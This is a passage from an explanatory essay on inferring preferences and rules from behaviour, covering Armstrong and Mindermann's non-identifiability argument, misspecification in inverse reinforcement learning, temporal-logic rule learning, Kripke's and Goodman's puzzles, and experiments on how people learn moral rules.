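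The argument carries over to rules. Suppose a robot always dries off before recharging if it is wet. Here are three explanations:

| Agent | Its rule | How it chooses its moves |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Recharge, but never while wet | Picks the moves most likely to satisfy the rule |
| Perverse | Never recharge, or recharge while wet at least once | Picks the moves least likely to satisfy the rule |
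| Rule-free | None, so every run is acceptable | Heads for a drying tile when wet and a recharging tile when dry |

The perverse agent's rule accepts exactly the runs that the competent agent's rule rejects. If a move gives the competent agent a 90% chance of satisfying its rule, it gives the perverse agent a 10% chance of satisfying its own. The competent agent maximises its chance and the perverse agent minimises its chance, so they make the same moves on every map. Behaviour on a new map could refute some versions of the rule-free explanation, such as "always follows this route", but not a version that already includes the agent's dispositions on every map.

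The choice of explanation affects how an assistant helps. An assistant using the perverse-agent explanation would push wet robots onto the charger, and one using the rule-free explanation would have no reason to keep them off it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider an agent whose reward is 1 for doing exactly what its policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. In terms of rules, this agent competently obeys "do precisely what I always do", so every habit counts as a rule. The dinner-table learner made a milder form of the same error when it treated a repeated order as compulsory.

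### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

The perverse agent seems far-fetched, and Occam's razor might appear to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They then reason as follows:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function produces the policy. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation.
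2. The rule-free explanation needs only the program for the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward.
3. The rule-free explanation is therefore close to the simplest explanation of any kind.
4. The perverse explanation needs only the competent one and two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. It is therefore about as simple as the competent one.

They prove these steps for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. They also conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest one. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable explanation would have to include the strength of this effect, which varies between products. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes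 change their minds when they hear an argument. Centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple procedure for separating aims from errors.

These reasons support the conjecture only weakly, because a long explanation may still be the shortest one available. On an eight-by-eight grid, a list of the robot's moves has to give one of four moves for each of the 64 squares, both when the robot is wet and when it is dry. That takes 256 bits for a single map. The shortest program for the robot's behaviour on thousands of maps may well consist of the rule and a general method of planning. The rule-free explanation would then be "do whatever a good planner with this rule would do", which contains the rule.

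In that case simplicity would favour the competent agent, but only slightly. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability and the two minus signs add four bits to the perverse agent's description, the competent agent is 16 times as probable. More data would never change this ratio, since both explanations make the same predictions. A language built around minimising instead of maximising could reverse the ratio.

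Simplicity is even less useful for telling a rule from a mistake. Suppose the robot always passes a nearby charger and uses a distant one. To explain this, the observer has to add either "use only the distant charger" to the rule or "overlooks the nearby charger" to the planner, and both additions are about equally long. This difficulty remains even if the conjecture is false.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because the rule-free explanation takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because the rule-free agent has the simplest possible reward and the agent that obeys its own habits has a very simple planner.

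Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which aims and errors are reasonable. They believe people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong.

### What the remedies assume

The most common remedy is to assume that people are nearly rational, for example that they usually succeed or that they minimise a cost function. This rules out the perverse agent. But if a model allows only for random errors, a mistake that someone makes every time will count as part of what they want.

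*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption. For each of several demonstrators, the observer sets a limit on how far that person might fall short of the best possible result. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so a new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can narrow toward the right reward functions even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators are varied enough and their limits are tight in the right places. In cases they construct, two standard methods that combine all the data into one score keep a fixed error.

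How far someone falls short depends on what they want, which the learner is trying to find out, so the limits on that shortfall have to come from another source. If a person performs worse than their stated limit, the learner may discard the true reward.

Another approach is to list the possible errors in advance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences in repeated games together with several kinds of error, including occasional lapses, planning only one step ahead and a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

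Repetition is much weaker evidence of a strict rule once the observer allows for habit. Suppose someone only wants the plate down before the fork, but repeats their last order 90% of the time out of habit and otherwise picks an acceptable order at random. Ten identical dinners then favour a fixed order over the looser rule by less than six to one, instead of the 59,049 to one that the dinner-table learner would calculate. But the observer has to know how strong the habit is, and ten identical dinners fit a strong habit as well as a strict rule.

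An observer can also study a person's errors on tasks where the goal is known, then use what they learn to infer the person's goals on other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this on simulated demonstrators with five kinds of bias. Learning how the demonstrators planned gave better estimates of their rewards than assuming a fixed model of their planning. Surprisingly, a learner that knew the reward for some tasks did not always do better than one that knew none. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the relation between behaviour and reward from cases with known rewards.

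This approach assumes that people make the same kinds of error in both sets of tasks, and that somebody knows their goals in the first set. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on tennis that assumes the server wants to win the game. With that goal fixed as the reward, the researchers can infer what the server believes about the likely results of each serve. If a player were losing on purpose, the researchers would wrongly infer that the player had strange beliefs.

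People can also say what they want. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot describes in ordinary language the preferences it has inferred, because demonstrations reveal little about features the person paid little attention to. Feedback can be useful even when the person misjudges what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of someone who overlooks a security flaw while evaluating pieces of code. A learner with information about what the evaluator believed about each piece can sometimes still recover the right values.

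Answering a question is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to speech. A perverse speaker could answer "no" whenever they are asked if they want something they do want. Listeners assume that speakers are sincere, understand the question and use words in the usual way. These assumptions are usually reasonable, but listeners can't derive them from the answers alone.

Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She pays to see his cards. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. Both explanations predict the same move, but an observer who could follow her reasoning could tell which is right. To do that, the observer has to know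 what each step represents. A variable called "probability of winning" might represent something else, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled with what they represent.

### Harmless and harmful errors about the demonstrator

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied which reward functions remain possible if the observer accepts one of these assumptions, and what happens if the assumption is slightly wrong. They analysed three standard models: a demonstrator who always takes a best action, the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, and a "Boltzmann-rational" demonstrator, who sometimes takes every action but takes higher-value actions more often.

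Two kinds of ambiguity remain under the last two models. The first comes from potential shaping, a change to the reward that cancels out over time. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 9 points on entering a drying tile and loses 10 on leaving it at the next step. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 9, and the visit leaves the total unchanged. An observer might still conclude that the agent likes drying tiles. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this as the basic limit on what expert behaviour can reveal about a reward.

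The second ambiguity involves chance. Suppose a move leaves the robot dry half the time and wet half the time. The average reward is 1 if both outcomes have a reward of 1, but also if the reward is 1,001 for ending up dry and −999 for ending up wet, so the robot behaves the same way in both cases.

Skalse and Abate prove that, despite both ambiguities, the learned reward ranks all policies correctly if it is used in the environment where the learner inferred it, with the same discount. The ranking can be wrong if either one changes. If the wind changes so that the robot ends up dry 50.1% of the time, the reward of 1 still averages 1, but the rewards of 1,001 and −999 now average 3. If the discount is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the robot loses half a point each time it visits the drying tile in the first example.

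The effect of an error in the observer's model of the demonstrator also depends on the model. If the observer misjudges how random a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator is, the learned reward still ranks policies correctly. If the observer only needs the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A model that assumes a perfect demonstrator tolerates no errors.

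None of the three models is safe if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount or the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank policies the same way. Even the smallest error of either kind makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common.

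These are worst cases, and a sensible learner would rarely choose a reward like 1,001 and −999. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which more accurate models of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. But someone who uses a standard method cannot assume that a small error in the model will cause only a small error in the reward.

Rules are less exposed to this problem because a run scores either 1 or 0. If the robot were equally likely to end up dry or wet, a learner could not tell "end up dry" from "end up wet" either. But after the wind changes, the robot satisfies one rule 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9% of the time, so confusing them does little harm. Over a short run, a small change in the environment can only slightly change the chance of satisfying any rule, though a large change can still make the wrong rule disastrous.

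### More experts and more environments

Several demonstrators who share a reward but face different conditions can remove much of the ambiguity. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when two maximum-entropy experts are enough. With one expert, the observer can assign any value to every square and still find a reward that fits, so the robot's 64-square grid leaves 64 numbers undetermined. With two experts there are 128 unknown values, but both must have the same reward for each of the four moves in each square, which gives 256 equations.

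These equations determine the reward, up to a constant added everywhere, exactly when their matrix has rank one less than the number of unknowns. Here the rank, which is the number of equations that don't follow from the others, has to be 127. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently.

No number of experts is enough if part of the environment changes independently of everything else. For example, a person may enjoy sunny days, but their choices don't affect the weather and so don't reveal this preference.

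Choosing the environments well reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Amin and Singh show that when an experimenter has only a fixed set of environments, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best possible strategy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee for noisy demonstrations. The learner first observes the expert in every available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide its choices. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

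The loss from using the learned reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* after *n* rounds, however many environments there are. In tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how random the expert is. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert departs from this model.

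None of these methods can detect a perverse agent, because it behaves exactly like its competent counterpart in every environment. The methods all assume that the demonstrator is trying to get more reward and mostly knows how.

### Scoring what the agent expected

Accidents are easier to separate from intentions than mistakes are, if the observer knows how likely each outcome was. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) compares two ways of scoring a candidate LTL rule. Both use a "violation cost", the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a run to make it satisfy the rule, with later steps counting for less.

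The first score compares the violation cost of the recorded runs with the expected cost of acting at random. The second uses the expected violation cost of a policy constructed from the actions the agent took in each situation. This expectation covers all the outcomes that chance might have produced, so bad luck in the recorded runs doesn't count against a rule.

The first test, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and "don't try" never does. The agent's rule was "always be in the good state", so it tried at every step. In three runs of ten steps, it reached the good state once. The researchers searched for short formulas 20 times with each score. From each search, they kept every formula that no other formula beat on both fit and length.

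When the search used what happened, it found the right rule in only 2 of the 20 runs. In the other 18, it returned a formula that nothing can satisfy, as long as the right rule and with the same score to seven decimal places. When the search used what the agent expected, it found the right rule in all 20 runs. Trying every time doubles the chance of success compared with acting randomly, and this difference is visible in the agent's choices even if it never succeeds. Some of these searches also returned longer formulas with better scores, so the observer still had to decide how much to value simplicity.

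In the second test, CleaningWorld, a robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, but its battery ran down after a few steps. It vacuumed in four of the ten steps and spent the other six docking, waiting and undocking. One unit of dirt was left at the end. Nothing happened by chance, so all three demonstrations were identical.

None of the 20 searches recovered the true rule, whichever score was used. They always found "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again", which are shorter, and the second also fitted slightly better than the true rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the simpler formulas describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same actions. The distinction could matter for a different robot, though. One that could clean the room by opening a drain could satisfy the simpler formulas without ever vacuuming.

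The second score also assumes that the agent and the observer agree about how likely each action is to work. If an agent wrongly believes that "don't try" works, its choices will point to the opposite rule. The score corrects for bad luck after a sensible choice, but a choice based on a mistaken belief still counts as evidence of what the agent wanted.

### Plus, quus and grue

Philosophers have raised a more basic doubt about whether there is always one right rule to find. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they previously meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so the answer should be 5.

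All of the person's earlier answers fit both rules. Remembering that they learned to count two heaps together doesn't settle which rule they were following, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Gold's theorem concerns what a learner can infer from examples, but Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about which rule the person was following, so even an observer who knew everything about their past couldn't find one.

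Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) raises a related problem about evidence. Goodman calls something "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, which makes it seem artificial, but a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colors, would need a date to define "green".

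The same problem arises with the robot's propositions. Suppose "wettish" means wet if the date is before 2030 and dry otherwise. Every run so far that satisfies "never recharge while wet" also satisfies "never recharge while wettish", and the two formulas are equally long. The rule learned by a learner that prefers short formulas therefore depends on the propositions its designers chose, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of complexity depends on the choice of programming language.

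One reply to Kripke is that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along, even if nobody asked. A membership query is meant to reveal such a disposition. Kripke objects that people have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and that they are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is still trying to add. To exclude their wrong answers, an observer would already have to know which rule they were following.

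If the number of automaton states is limited, a finite set of answers determines the rule. But the limit is an assumption about the person, and the method still requires answers without mistakes.

David Lewis gave another reply in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), arguing that some properties are more natural than others. If green is more natural than grue, and addition more natural than quaddition, they are also better candidates for what people mean. This would justify giving a learner a vocabulary of natural properties and a preference for short formulas. But people also follow rules with unnatural boundaries. A bank's "working day" excludes weekends and an irregular list of holidays, and a learner that preferred natural properties might dismiss the holidays as noise. Goodman's answer was that people should project the terms they have successfully projected before. This favours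 "working day" in a bank but helps little with a new term.

Kripke responds by appealing to the community. Other people count someone as adding if that person's answers generally agree with theirs, and correct the person if not. An observer can apply this idea to public rules, such as those of traffic or arithmetic, by collecting data from many people. Critics reply that the sceptic can ask the same question about the whole community's past answers. Communal practice also helps little with a private rule, such as one person's wish that their robot touch water at most three times.

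### How people infer the scope of moral rules

People learn rules despite these problems, and experiments can reveal some of the assumptions they use. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar, Lopez and colleagues (2016) studied how people decide what a rule covers. A rule about litter, for example, might forbid only dropping it, or might also forbid leaving other people's litter on the ground. Children are rarely told such limits explicitly, yet adults commonly distinguish between causing harm and allowing it.

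Nichols and colleagues explain this with the size principle, which favours the narrower of two hypotheses when both fit the examples. Suppose half of the possible violations of the broader litter rule consist of leaving litter that is already there. If a learner hears only about people dropping litter, each violation favours the narrower prohibition by two to one, and three favour it by eight to one. The size principle leads to a more permissive rule when the examples are violations, as they are here, and to a stricter one when they are acceptable behaviour, as at the dinner table.

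In the experiments, adults learned unfamiliar rules from sample violations. After seeing just one case of someone intentionally bringing about an outcome, participants inferred that the rule didn't cover allowing it. One example is weak evidence by the size principle alone, so participants probably expected from the start that rules would cover only what people intentionally bring about.

In *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) tested where that expectation might come from. Some participants learned three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, while others learned three that prohibited only producing it. The first group was more likely to think a new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. Learning three such rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In another study, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely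 to think a new rule covered accidents too.

Goodman called such general expectations about what hypotheses in an area are like "overhypotheses". Ayars and Nichols suggest that people may acquire their assumptions about rules this way, without needing an innate bias. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the researchers told participants which acts were violations, so participants didn't have to work from behaviour alone.

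What people conclude about cases a rule doesn't mention also depends on how they learned the rule. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) found that people who learned prohibitions tended to think that other acts were allowed, while people who learned permissions tended to think that other acts were forbidden. If people treat a demonstration as a list of permissions, they may therefore infer a stricter rule than the demonstrator intended.
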